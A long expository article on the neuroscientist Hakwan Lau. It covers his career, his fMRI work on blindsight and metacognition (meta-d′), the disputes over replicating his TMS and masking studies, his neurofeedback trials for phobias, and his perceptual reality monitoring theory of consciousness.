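# Hakwan Lau: his career, research and dispute with consciousness science

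## Training, posts and the first experiments with Richard Passingham

Hakwan Lau is a neuroscientist from Hong Kong who studies how the brain produces subjective experience and how people judge their own perception. He co-directs the Center for Neuroscience Imaging Research in South Korea, with support from the Institute for Basic Science, and is professor of biomedical engineering at Sungkyunkwan University, according to *Hakwan Lau*, a profile on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. He is known for laboratory work on visual awareness and for telling his colleagues bluntly where he thinks they go wrong. Phillips and Brown, reviewing his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, call him "a unique and forceful voice" in the science of consciousness.

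Lau makes his main complaint in *The End of Consciousness*, the abstract of a public lecture, where he objects that researchers "systematically conflate" having subjective experience with being able to respond meaningfully to external stimuli. His best-known early experiment used a brain scanner to try to separate the two, and much of his later work, including his disputes, returns to the same distinction.

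Lau uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, which is what it is like for someone to see, feel or otherwise undergo something. Task performance is how accurately a person or system detects or identifies a stimulus, regardless of any experience. The two usually go together. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light usually also has the experience of seeing red.

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first arrive in the cortex, have blindsight. They say they are blind in the affected part of the visual field. But when an experimenter makes them choose between two alternatives, or move their eyes to a target they deny seeing, they do well above chance, in some cases better than 80 per cent correct. They still insist that they are guessing. That judgement is an example of metacognition, which means judging one's own mental processes,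 such as how confident one is in having seen correctly.

Lau suggests that the brain region left out in blindsight is the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. The blindsight researcher Lawrence Weiskrantz had suggested before him that visual signals may have to reach this region before a person sees consciously, as LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recount in *A little history goes a long way*. The prefrontal cortex gets its direct visual input from areas next to the primary visual cortex, so damage to the primary visual cortex does not cut the route, but it may disturb the signals enough that they no longer spread forward normally.

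### From Hong Kong to London

Lau came to consciousness research from philosophy. According to his CV, he studied cognitive science at the University of Hong Kong from 1998 to 2001 and earned a first-class degree, with a thesis called "The Problem of Division of Phenomenal Labour". (Philosophers use "phenomenal" to describe the felt side of mental life.) His supervisor, J. Y. F. Lau, was in the philosophy department, where Hakwan Lau also worked part-time as a research and teaching assistant.

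Lau then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship and took a doctorate in experimental psychology between 2001 and 2005. His thesis, "Brain Mechanisms of Spontaneous Actions", was about movements that people start of their own accord, and Richard Passingham and R. D. Rogers supervised it. Passingham, whom Phillips and Brown describe as a distinguished British neuroscientist, became Lau's main mentor early in his career. He also supervised Lau's postdoctoral fellowship at the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging in London, which Lau began in 2004, before he finished his doctorate, and held until 2007. The two men worked together for about six years and published together as late as 2011. Lau was a visiting fellow at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris from March to August 2007, and he started his first faculty job that autumn.

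| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2007 – 2014 | Assistant professor; associate professor from 2012 | Columbia University, New York |
| From 2010 | Research fellow (external principal investigator) | Donders Institute, Radboud University Nijmegen |
| 2012 – 2013 | Visiting adjunct assistant professor | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
| Summer 2014 – summer 2021 | Associate professor; professor from summer 2018 | UCLA |
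| Autumn 2017 – summer 2020 | Associate professor; professor from autumn 2018 (both on leave from UCLA) | University of Hong Kong |
| July 2021 – August 2024 | Team leader | RIKEN Center for Brain Science, Japan |
| September 2024 – March 2025 | Visiting principal investigator | RIKEN Center for Brain Science, Japan |
| From September 2024 | Co-director; professor of biomedical engineering | Institute for Basic Science and Sungkyunkwan University, South Korea |

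These dates come from the CV, which says Lau left UCLA for RIKEN in 2021. The lecture notice puts the move in 2022. Sungkyunkwan University's profile matches the CV, but the wording is so similar that it is hardly an independent check.

The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness gave Lau its William James Prize in 2005, the year he finished his doctorate. In 2012 the Association for Psychological Science elected him a fellow and gave him the Janet Taylor Spence Award for transformative early-career contributions. By October 2024 his CV listed 13 former students and postdocs who had gone on to faculty posts or their own laboratories. Two Templeton Foundation grants, both starting in 2011, funded work that continued his interests from the Passingham years. Lau studied free will and the functions of awareness with the philosopher Tim Bayne. He also worked with the philosopher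 Ned Block and the neuroscientist Floris de Lange, aiming to decide between philosophical theories of consciousness through experiments.

### Experiments on intention

Lau's doctoral work already shows how he likes to design experiments. Neuroscientists had linked the dorsal prefrontal cortex, particularly area 46, with willed actions, which a person chooses without an external cue. But someone who has to keep choosing freely also tends to hold earlier choices in mind and pay close attention to the choosing, and either could explain extra brain activity in the scans.

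In a 2004 study, Lau reduced the memory difference by showing new stimuli on every trial. He then compared free selection with a task in which the stimuli dictated the response but people still had to attend to selecting it. Activity in the dorsal prefrontal cortex did not differ significantly between the two. Lau concluded that the area is involved in attention to the selection of action and has no unique role in starting an action from within. Free selection was closely associated with activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and helps to prepare movements.

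"Attention to intention", published in *Science* on 20 February 2004, examined that second region. People made movements whenever they liked while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner tracked their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In one condition they attended to their intention to move, and in the other to the movement itself. Their outward behaviour was the same in both, so any difference in brain activity had to come from what they were attending to.

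Attending to the intention raised activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, the right dorsal prefrontal cortex and the left intraparietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain. Of the last two, only the prefrontal region became more strongly coupled with the pre-supplementary motor area, meaning that their activity rose and fell together more closely. Lau and his co-workers concluded that activity in the pre-supplementary motor area reflects the representation of intention.

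The inference depends on the reasonable premise that attending to something increases activity where the brain represents it. The coupling is consistent with the prefrontal cortex directing attention and the motor area representing the object of that attention. The experiment showed where activity changes when people turn their attention inward, but it did not show whether the intention people feel causes the movement.

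### Why accuracy has to match

Lau's next experiment moved from action to vision but kept the same design, in which behaviour was equal and the inner state differed. Researchers usually looked for the brain basis of conscious seeing by showing people faint or brief stimuli, sorting the trials into those they saw and those they missed, and subtracting one set of brain images from the other. They attributed the remaining activity to consciousness.

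But people are generally also more accurate about things they see, because a stronger signal reaches the brain and more of it gets through to later stages. The subtraction therefore mixes at least two differences, one in experience and one in performance, and an area that only helps to get the answer right will look like an area for consciousness. Blindsight makes this a concern because it suggests that a brain can get the answer right without the experience.

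Experimenters have to find conditions that yield equal accuracy from the start, because discarding the errors and comparing only correct trials does not make the conditions equivalent. *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, a review of the method, rejects this kind of after-the-fact selection, and a simplified example shows the problem. Suppose a person choosing between two shapes either identifies the shape or guesses at random on each trial. Someone who scores 60 per cent has identified the shape on 20 per cent of trials and guessed correctly on another 40, so two in three correct answers are luck. Someone who scores 90 per cent has identified it on 80 per cent and guessed correctly on 10, so only one in nine correct answers is luck. The two sets of correct trials therefore still differ greatly in how much information the brain had about the shape.

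Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, found such conditions in a visual effect called metacontrast masking. A white square or diamond flashes on a black screen, and shortly afterwards a second figure, the mask, appears with its inner edge fitting closely around the place where the shape was. The mask makes the shape harder to identify, but how much harder depends on the delay between the two. People do well when the delay is very short, worse when it is somewhat longer, and better again when it is longer still. A plot of accuracy against delay is therefore U-shaped, and the experimenter can choose two delays, one on each arm of the U, that give the same accuracy.

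Lau and Passingham chose delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds. After each trial, the volunteers reported whether the shape was a square or a diamond, then whether they had seen it or guessed. Accuracy was very similar at the two delays, but at the shorter one volunteers more often said they had guessed. Lau and Passingham used the term "relative blindsight" for this effect, in which healthy people who are equally accurate in two conditions report less seeing in one of them.

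The behavioural effect is reliable. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the procedure with 30 undergraduates, who each completed 84 trials at every one of eight delays. At 35 and 105 milliseconds, the nearest equivalents of the original pair, accuracy did not differ (p = .57), but the students said "seen" significantly less often at the shorter delay (p < .005). In an online atlas of replications, FORRT's entry under the 2006 paper's title lists one successful replication, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016. It omits Jannati and Di Lollo, whose result is stronger evidence for the effect because they were trying to refute the interpretation.

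In the scanner, only one area, in the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (area 46), was more active at the longer delay, when people more often reported seeing the target. Activity in the parietal cortex did not differ significantly even at liberal statistical thresholds, according to extracts from the paper in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006), a post on Deric Bownds's MindBlog. When Lau and Passingham compared correct with incorrect trials, they found widespread activity across ventral prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal areas. This pattern looked much like the network that earlier studies had tied to consciousness, so they argued that some of those studies may have been detecting differences in performance.

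This was a pointed criticism of a young field's main results. The difference found in area 46 supports it better than the lack of one in the parietal cortex, since a scan can easily miss a small difference. The timing of the mask also differed between the two conditions, but Lau and Passingham report a further analysis that ruled this out as the source of the prefrontal activity.

### What the scans leave open

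A scan of this kind shows which areas are more active when people report seeing, but not whether that activity produces the experience. Area 46 might generate conscious vision, or it might become active afterwards, when a volunteer considers whether to press "seen" or "guessed". The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Lau's own earlier experiment had connected the same region with attention to selecting a response. Finding out whether the area is necessary requires interfering with it or studying people who have lost it, and the 2006 paper proposed giving the task to patients with damage there.

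LeDoux, Michel and Lau cite some evidence from brain damage. Nakamura and Mishkin lesioned the frontal and parietal lobes on one side of monkeys' brains and cut the other side's frontal and parietal lobes off from the visual cortex. The monkeys behaved as though blind, although they still had visual cortex. This is causal evidence, but the damage included parietal as well as frontal tissue. The monkeys also lost all visual task performance, and Lau's argument is that performance and experience are different things.

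In 2011 Lau and Passingham returned to blindsight itself, working with Navindra Persaud and others. They studied a patient who had it in only part of the visual field, so they could compare conscious vision with blindsight in the same brain. Prefrontal activity was again higher for conscious vision, but the paper's title also named the parietal cortex, which fits poorly with the 2006 finding. A commentary in Discover made the natural objection that probably not all the active areas were directly linked to awareness, and that nobody knew which ones were.

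Matching also raises a philosophical problem. Lau treats the capacity to perform as a confound, something that accompanies consciousness and that a careful experimenter should hold constant. Phillips and Brown point out that it may instead be part of consciousness. If seeing something consciously partly consists in having good information about it, then matching accuracy removes some of what the experimenter wanted to find. It would be like comparing how famous two people are after correcting for how often strangers recognise them, when being recognised is a large part of being famous. Blindsight does not settle this, even if it is wholly unconscious, because a component can occur without the whole. Matching can still identify what varies with reported experience once accuracy is fixed. Deciding whether that is all of consciousness or only a remainder requires a view about what consciousness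 is, which brain scans do not provide.

Jannati and Di Lollo object that at 33 milliseconds the eye fuses the shape and the mask into one image, in which four small black triangles of background remain visible. Observers can work out from the triangles whether the shape was a square or a diamond. At 100 milliseconds they see the shape itself. Accuracy is equal, but observers are using different cues, and they may be less willing to say "seen" about a shape they have inferred.

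To test this, Jannati and Di Lollo asked 22 new observers to find which side of a small array was missing a dot, a task with one cue throughout. Accuracy matched at two pairs of delays, and in both pairs the rate of "seen" reports matched too, so there was no relative blindsight. This is good evidence that the original effect depends on the particular display, though a null result from 22 people in a different task cannot rule out that other displays would produce it. The objection also doesn't explain the brain data very well. If working out the shape from triangles made the difference, one might expect more prefrontal activity at the short delay, but Lau and Passingham found more at the long one.

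The two critics also showed that a small change in wording could shift the reports. For 11 more observers, they changed the instruction from pressing a button "if you actually saw the target" to pressing it "if you think that you saw the target". Reports of seeing rose markedly, but accuracy did not change.

In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi replicated the 2006 experiment. The effect disappeared when they measured accuracy with a forced-choice test free of response bias, or when they varied how strict people were about saying "seen". They also found no relative blindsight when they used bias-free measures of both accuracy and awareness, with awareness measured from confidence ratings. They concluded that relative blindsight amounts to variation in response bias.

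How damaging that is depends on what the threshold for saying "seen" represents. If it is only a habit of answering, more cautious in one condition than in the other, the volunteers in the 2006 experiment may have had the same experience at both delays and described it differently. Phillips and Brown note that the brain may instead apply its own threshold before it treats a signal as genuine perception, a possibility that Lau's later theory allows. Moving that threshold would change the experience as well as the report. Researchers cannot tell from a button press which kind of threshold has moved. The problem also extends well beyond this experiment. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2024) found that where people place the threshold distorts neural measures of both conscious and unconscious processing, and that the most widely used scale for rating awareness does not prevent this.

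In 2007, Lau and Passingham reported that stimuli people do not consciously see can still prepare the brain for one task or another. Lau has since accepted that studies of this type fail to establish a complete absence of awareness, partly because a cautious person will deny seeing things that they faintly saw. He needed a way to measure how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how readily they say yes, and his group later developed one, called meta-d′.

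## Measuring metacognition and reducing fear without exposure

While he was at Columbia, Lau developed meta-d′, a measure of metacognition, with Brian Maniscalco. Researchers who study metacognition usually ask people to rate their confidence after each answer, and the simplest way to use the ratings is to average them. But some people give high ratings to everything, so two people who are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones may have very different averages. Metacognitive bias is the general tendency to give high or low ratings, and metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

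Correlating confidence with accuracy still mixes sensitivity with bias because it uses the raw ratings, as *Building worlds of your own*, a 2026 paper on metacognitive bias, explains. The correlation also depends on how difficult the task is. Someone who finds a task easy has plenty of evidence to judge their answers by, while someone who barely sees the stimulus has little, even if both use what they have equally well. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, argued that these two problems made the available measures inadequate and proposed one that would avoid them.

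### From d′ to meta-d′

Their measure extends signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of how people tell a signal from background noise. Each stimulus produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies randomly from trial to trial along a bell curve, and the person says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. The hit rate is how often they say "yes" when the signal is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say it when the signal is absent. Task performance is then

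d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations. With 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms, the two values are about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. A person who says "yes" more freely might have 93 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms, which also gives a d′ of about 2. The threshold has moved but the ability has not.

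Maniscalco and Lau calculate meta-d′ by applying the same theory to confidence ratings. An ideal observer's confidence would draw on exactly the same evidence as their answer, so the theory can use their d′ to predict how often they will be confident when right and when wrong. Real people usually do worse than this prediction. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings a real person gave.

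Suppose an ideal observer has a d′ of 2, no bias towards either answer, and high confidence in 59 per cent of their correct answers. The theory predicts high confidence in only 14 per cent of their errors. A real person with the same d′ also has high confidence in 59 per cent of their correct answers, but in 26 per cent of their errors. An ideal observer with a d′ of about 1.4 would produce those ratings, so this person's meta-d′ is 1.4. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7, which means that the person uses about 70 per cent of the signal available for the answers when rating their confidence. Maniscalco's online guide, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, also offers subtraction, which gives −0.6 here. Researchers can use either calculation to adjust for task performance after collecting the data, whereas Lau and Passingham had to find two masking delays with equal accuracy.

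Researchers have used the measure well outside vision laboratories. *Drops in confidence precede symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) uses the ratio to compare people with different perceptual abilities, and *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (2025) applies the same general approach to autism.

However, the measure's accuracy depends on its underlying model. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) describes meta-d′ as one of the field's most influential frameworks but notes that it assumes particular bell-shaped distributions, and tests alternatives from information theory. A single score can also hide differences between kinds of answer. According to *I know that I know* (2023), people are more confident in correct than in incorrect reports of a signal, but less confident in correct than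 in incorrect denials of one. In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau offer a version of the measure that treats each kind of answer separately.

Confidence is also only one part of metacognition. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025), a commentary in Neuron, discusses work by Dijkstra and colleagues on how people judge whether they are seeing something or imagining it. The judgement depends on signals in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, which higher regions monitor. Meta-d′ doesn't capture this judgement directly, because it uses only answers and confidence ratings.

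### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Two years before the 2012 paper, Lau's group used meta-d′ to test whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary for metacognition, which scans alone could not show. Rounis, Maniscalco, Rothwell, Passingham and Lau (2010) disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull. They gave each side 300 pulses in 20 seconds, a pattern that researchers believe dampens activity for some minutes afterwards.

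The 20 volunteers saw a square and a diamond side by side, followed by a mask, and reported which shape was on which side and whether they had seen the shapes clearly. A computer adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75 per cent. Each volunteer received both real and sham stimulation. Real stimulation reduced meta-d′ minus d′ by about 0.4 compared with the sham, while accuracy stayed the same. Lau's account of the prefrontal cortex had lacked this sort of causal evidence.

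A group at the University of Sussex repeated the experiment with some changes and did not reproduce the result. In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) assigned 90 volunteers to five groups. The two most relevant here are one that received stimulation on both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and one that received it at the top of the head. They preferred stimulation at the top of the head to a sham because prefrontal stimulation can make the face twitch, so volunteers in the earlier experiment could probably tell when it was real. They also asked about confidence instead of clarity.

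After exclusions, each of the two groups had 12 people, and metacognition did not differ significantly between them. In a second experiment, 17 of 27 volunteers gave usable data on the first day. Seven showed a change of at least 0.4 after prefrontal stimulation, but metacognition improved in four of them. Nobody showed the expected pattern of worse metacognition after prefrontal stimulation and no change after stimulation at the top of the head.

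The dispute came to centre on the exclusions. Bor and colleagues had dropped anyone whose hit or false-alarm rates, for either the answers or the confidence ratings, fell below 5 per cent or above 95. The z function is very steep at these extremes, so a handful of trials can change meta-d′ greatly. Going from 50 to 54 per cent changes z by 0.10, but going from 95 to 99 per cent changes it by 0.68. With these people included, the prefrontal group did significantly worse than the control group (p = .037, one-sided). Bor and colleagues considered the result spurious, partly because it came more from an unexpected improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal one. By their criteria, 13 of the 20 people in the 2010 study had unusable data.

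Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, replied with 1,000 simulated experiments in which the effect was real and 1,000 in which it was absent. Excluding people raised the rate of false positives only from 4.6 to 4.8 per cent. An effect appeared in the full sample and vanished after the exclusions, as it had at Sussex, in 8.9 per cent of the simulations with a real effect and 2.9 per cent of those without. Starting from even odds, that makes the probability of a real effect 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029), or about 75 per cent. Ruby and colleagues concluded that the Sussex data supported the original finding.

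That conclusion is too strong. The simulations counted an effect only if it passed what was effectively a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The Sussex p-value of .037 was one-sided and would be about .07 on a two-sided test, so the simulations would not have counted it as an effect. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reported that two other methods of estimating meta-d′ showed no significant difference even with everyone included. They also argued that researchers should exclude failed measurements regardless of the effect on the false positive rate.

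Ruby and colleagues had a stronger argument about sample size. In their simulations, the Sussex group's first experiment had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a real effect after exclusions, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against the effect. But they estimated the chance for the 2010 design at 31 per cent and acknowledged that both studies were too small. When they applied the Sussex group's exclusion criteria to the 2010 data, seven people remained and the effect disappeared.

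Lau co-authored the preprint of the reply, *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate conscious perception with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Ruby, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2017). He declined to be listed as an author on the published version because he disagreed with several editorial decisions during the review. Ruby and colleagues thank him in the acknowledgements for help with the design, analysis and writing.

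The 2010 experiment is weak evidence on its own. The wider evidence for the prefrontal cortex's role in metacognition is stronger, and some of it comes from patients. Ruby and colleagues cite work by Fleming and others in which people with prefrontal damage lost about half of their metacognitive efficiency, although the study included only seven such patients. They also cite an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues in which stimulating the region improved metacognition, possibly because the pulses reached a part further forward. Even a clear loss of metacognition would not show that someone's experience had changed, unless metacognition and experience are as closely connected as Lau believes.

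### Felt fear and the body's response to threat

Ruby and colleagues also cite a study that used a different method to investigate the prefrontal cortex. Cortese, Amano, Koizumi, Kawato and Lau (2016) gave people feedback on their own brain activity, which shifted their confidence without changing their accuracy. This kind of training is called decoded neurofeedback, and Mitsuo Kawato, of the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) in Kyoto, is the inventor on the patents for it. Lau's group adopted it to treat fear.

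Lau had a strategic reason for moving towards clinical research. In the abstract for his seminar *Towards a Translational Neuroscience of Consciousness*, he acknowledged that other researchers hotly contested his findings about the prefrontal cortex and that such disputes were hard to resolve. He proposed judging theories by whether they led to useful treatments. If researchers did that, he wrote, "both science and the patients will always win", whoever lost the argument.

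Fear suited Lau's research because Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, had distinguished the conscious feeling of being afraid from the body's defensive response to a threat, which includes sweating and activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. In LeDoux's account, the two often occur together but depend on different brain mechanisms. He prefers to call the second a threat response rather than fear, and he suggested that a treatment might change it without changing the feeling. Lau saw this as the same separation between responding and experiencing that he had studied in vision. The two men later wrote together about fear, mental disorders and consciousness. From 2019 to 2021, Lau held part of a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant, led by LeDoux, on survival circuits in the brain.

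### Neuro-reinforcement

The standard treatment for a phobia is exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. It works well for those who complete it, but many people find it too unpleasant. *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, 2018) cites an average dropout rate of about 16 per cent across anxiety and trauma disorders, with some reports as high as 70 per cent. The paper's alternative, neuro-reinforcement, rewards people when their brain activity matches the pattern for a feared animal, without showing them the animal.

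The method starts with a decoder, a program that learns from brain scans to recognise the activity pattern for, say, a snake. The person later lies in the scanner with no snake in view and tries for six seconds to "activate a pattern in their brain". The decoder then estimates how closely the activity resembles the snake pattern, and a disc appears on the screen. The closer the match, the bigger the disc and the more money the person earns. The person knows about the money but doesn't know that the pattern represents a snake, and learns by trial and error to produce it more often. Repeatedly pairing the pattern with reward is meant to weaken its link to the threat response.

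Koizumi and others had earlier used the method on stimuli that people feared because the researchers had paired them with electric shocks. The researchers could record the brain patterns before giving any shocks. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* (2019) explains why this doesn't transfer easily to patients, who arrive already afraid. Building a decoder in the usual way would mean repeatedly showing them what they fear, which the treatment is supposed to avoid.

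Lau's group solved this by building the decoder from other people's brains. The fine layout of activity differs from one brain to the next, so one person's snake pattern can't simply be looked for in another. A technique called hyperalignment makes the translation in these steps:

1. A group of people view pictures of many animals and objects, including snakes, in the scanner.
2. The person in treatment views the same categories except snakes.
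3. A computer finds the rotations and scalings that line up everyone's responses to the categories they share, which creates a common space.
4. The computer carries the group's snake patterns through the common space into the layout of the treated person's brain.
5. It trains a snake decoder there.

For the 2018 study, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues showed 30 people 3,600 pictures from 40 categories and recorded activity in the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain where activity patterns differ between kinds of object. Decoders built from 29 other people's data were trained on far more data than decoders built from a person's own, and were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent.

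Seventeen of the 30 had a high fear of at least two animals, though not diagnosed phobias, and went on to five days of training. A computer picked one feared animal as the target and another as the control. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which, a level of blinding that psychological treatments rarely achieve. When asked afterwards which of the two was the target, participants chose correctly 47 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give.

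When participants looked at pictures of the target animal after training, their amygdala response (p = .028) and skin conductance, a measure of sweating (p = .014), were lower than before. Neither measure changed significantly for the control animal. Reported fear did not change, as Cushing and colleagues confirmed in the later trial.

The control animal makes it unlikely that the fall came only from getting used to the scanner or the pictures. But the sample was small, and participants had seen the feared animals while researchers gathered data for the decoders. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues noted that the result agreed exactly with the prediction of LeDoux, who was also the journal's editor for the paper. They suggested that the feeling might have stayed the same because participants did not know what the training was for, and that patients who knew might notice the change in their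 bodies.

### The phobia trial

The next step was a trial with patients at UCLA. According to Lau's CV, the US National Institute of Mental Health initially budgeted about $1.25 million for it, with Lau as principal investigator until 2021, Michelle Craske as co-investigator and Kawato as consultant. Cushing, Lau and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*. They recruited 23 people who each had at least two animal phobias and randomly assigned them to one, three or five days of training. This time the researchers built the decoders without showing participants the animals they feared. Participants saw happy human faces instead, and 22 people without phobias supplied the patterns of brain activity for the animals.

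The pandemic and the end of the funding stopped recruitment early, which left 18 people for the main analysis instead of the planned 30. The amygdala response to the target animal fell significantly (p = .046), and more than the response to the control animal (p = .033 for the difference). That was the main prediction, but the margin was narrow, with falls of 0.60 units for the target and 0.43 for the control. After training, the two responses were practically the same. Since every participant had the training, the trial can't show how much of either fall would have happened without it.

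Skin conductance could not show whether training reduced fear, because the nine people with complete recordings had no reliable response to the animals they feared even before training. Participants became quicker at judging the size of the target animal, a task that fear normally slows, but the difference from the control animal just missed significance (p = .055).

Reported fear of the target rose from 3.63 to 3.87, which was not a statistically significant change (p = .15). Participants knew that the training was meant to treat phobia, so Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues' explanation looks less likely. Cushing and colleagues had predicted that the ratings would stay the same, in line with LeDoux's account. The result is a weak test of that account, because a study with 17 usable sets of ratings could easily miss a moderate change. Cushing and colleagues also point out that the pictures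 of animals may not have frightened people much to begin with. The finding is less welcome for patients, because the feeling of fear is a large part of what they want to be rid of.

Sithara, Choudhary and Kathiresan criticised the trial in a letter to *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences*. They argued that the largest improvements came from outliers, that a third of the participants got worse, and that the amygdala response seemed to rise in the group with five days of training. They also suggested that participants might have met their feared animals in daily life between the two tests.

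Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Response to: Examining the therapeutic potential and risks of multivoxel neuroreinforcement for specific phobias*, answered the first point convincingly. The most extreme improvement in the amygdala response was 2.24 standard deviations from the mean, and the main result remained significant without it (p = .038). They also replied that the apparent worsening in some participants was not significant, and that the groups with different amounts of training did not differ significantly. But with about six people in each group, the trial was unlikely to detect a harmful effect of longer training.

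The researchers argued that chance encounters with the animals did not explain the result, because ordinary exposure should also have reduced reported fear, which had not fallen. They had also selected people who avoided the animals. Their answer is reasonable, but it assumes that a few brief encounters would work like a course of therapy. They agreed that future studies should monitor exposure more closely.

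Cushing and colleagues suggest that neuro-reinforcement might still help as a first step, if a calmer bodily response makes patients more willing to begin exposure therapy and stay with it. To find out, researchers would need to test whether people will go nearer to a real spider or snake after the training, which the trial did not do. It also had no follow-up visit to measure how long the change in the amygdala lasts.

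## A theory of consciousness and the question of machines

Lau's experiments on vision and on fear both depend on the difference between responding to something and experiencing it. In his open-access book *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022), he proposes a brain mechanism that would account for the difference. His proposal is a higher-order theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* defines by the claim that a mental state is conscious because of a higher-order representation directed at it. On this view, a brain that represents an apple sees it unconsciously unless the brain also represents its own seeing.

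Critics have often found this too intellectual, since a baby can presumably see red without having thoughts about its own mind. Lau's version requires much less. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that the monitoring happens automatically and takes no mental effort. Young children and smart animals presumably have it too, he said, even if they have no explicit idea of a self.

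### Seeing an apple and imagining one

Lau calls his theory perceptual reality monitoring. It starts from the fact that neurons that respond to a red, round object can fire for different reasons. There may be an apple on the table, the person may be imagining one, or the neurons may be firing at random. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, point out that imagination and perception share brain mechanisms, so the brain needs some way to tell them apart. Random firing can be just as misleading. The philosopher Matthias Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, cites evidence that neurons tuned to faces can fire as strongly on their own as when a face is present.

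Lau therefore proposes a second mechanism, the discriminator, which classifies the activity by its likely source. Michel suggests several cues it could use. The most important is probably how far the activity rises above the usual level of noise. Another is control, since people can turn an imagined red apple green at will but can't do the same to one they see. Control can't be the only cue, because people also control much of what they see by moving their eyes.

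The discriminator's output is a kind of label. Michel compares it to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the address of some data without copying the data. If the brain activity representing the apple is at address 101, the label for the apple on the table amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now", and the label for the imagined apple to "101 is internally generated". Information about the apple's colour and shape remains in the visual cortex, where other parts of the brain can use the address to find it.

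With the first label, the person consciously sees an apple and strongly tends to believe it is there. The tendency persists even when they know it isn't, as with a visual illusion. If the discriminator wrongly gives that label to imagination or noise, the person hallucinates an apple. If it gives no label, the person experiences nothing, although the visual activity may still guide what they do.

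But imagining an apple is also an experience, so a single test for whether a signal reflects the present world can't cover every case. Lau accepts that the mechanism must also label some activity as memory or imagination. Phillips and Brown ask whether one system makes all these decisions or several systems make similar ones, and they find the theory underspecified on this and other points.

Blindsight could occur when the discriminator misclassifies a real signal as noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some visual neurons fire 50 times a second by chance and 80 times when a shape is present, and that the discriminator classifies anything above 65 as a real signal. Damage to the primary visual cortex might lower the two rates to 10 and 40. The shape still raises the rate by 30, so the patient can choose correctly between two alternatives. But if the discriminator still uses the old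 threshold, it classifies 40 as noise and the patient sees nothing. Lau first proposed an explanation of this kind in 2008.

### Consciousness without broadcast

According to the best-known rival theory, a representation becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain, so that many systems can use it, including those for attention, memory, planning and speech. "Local" theorists think that certain activity in the sensory areas is enough for consciousness. Lau's view is between the two. He thinks that the sensory areas supply the content of an experience and that the prefrontal cortex makes a necessary but modest contribution.

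Suppose someone isn't attending to an apple at the edge of their vision. If the discriminator labels the activity as a reliable signal, Lau's theory implies that the person experiences the apple, even if the information goes no further. A broadcast theorist would say that they don't experience it until the information reaches the other systems. In his book, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Lau’s Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, Lau calls further processing "only a potential consequence" of the experience.

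Lau thinks his theory can explain why people say they see a whole rich scene at once, when only a small part of it seems to be available for broadcast. In experiments, people are overconfident about what they see at the edge of vision and more often report things that are not there. Lau infers that the threshold is lower in that region, an effect he calls inflation. Phillips and Brown note that inflation makes the experience itself rich, though unreliable, only if the lower threshold is in the discriminator and not in later judgement.

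Other evidence fits the theory. According to Michel, when the visual cortex is more excitable just before a stimulus, people report more things that aren't there and rate what they see as clearer, although they are no more accurate. A discriminator that assumed a constant level of noise would make these errors. When Rahnev, Lau and others added noise directly to the visual cortex in 2012, accuracy fell but confidence rose. Images that experimenters keep fixed on the retina, for example with a tiny projector on a contact lens, usually fade from view. Michel suggests this happens because objects in the world rarely follow the eye, so the discriminator rejects the signal.

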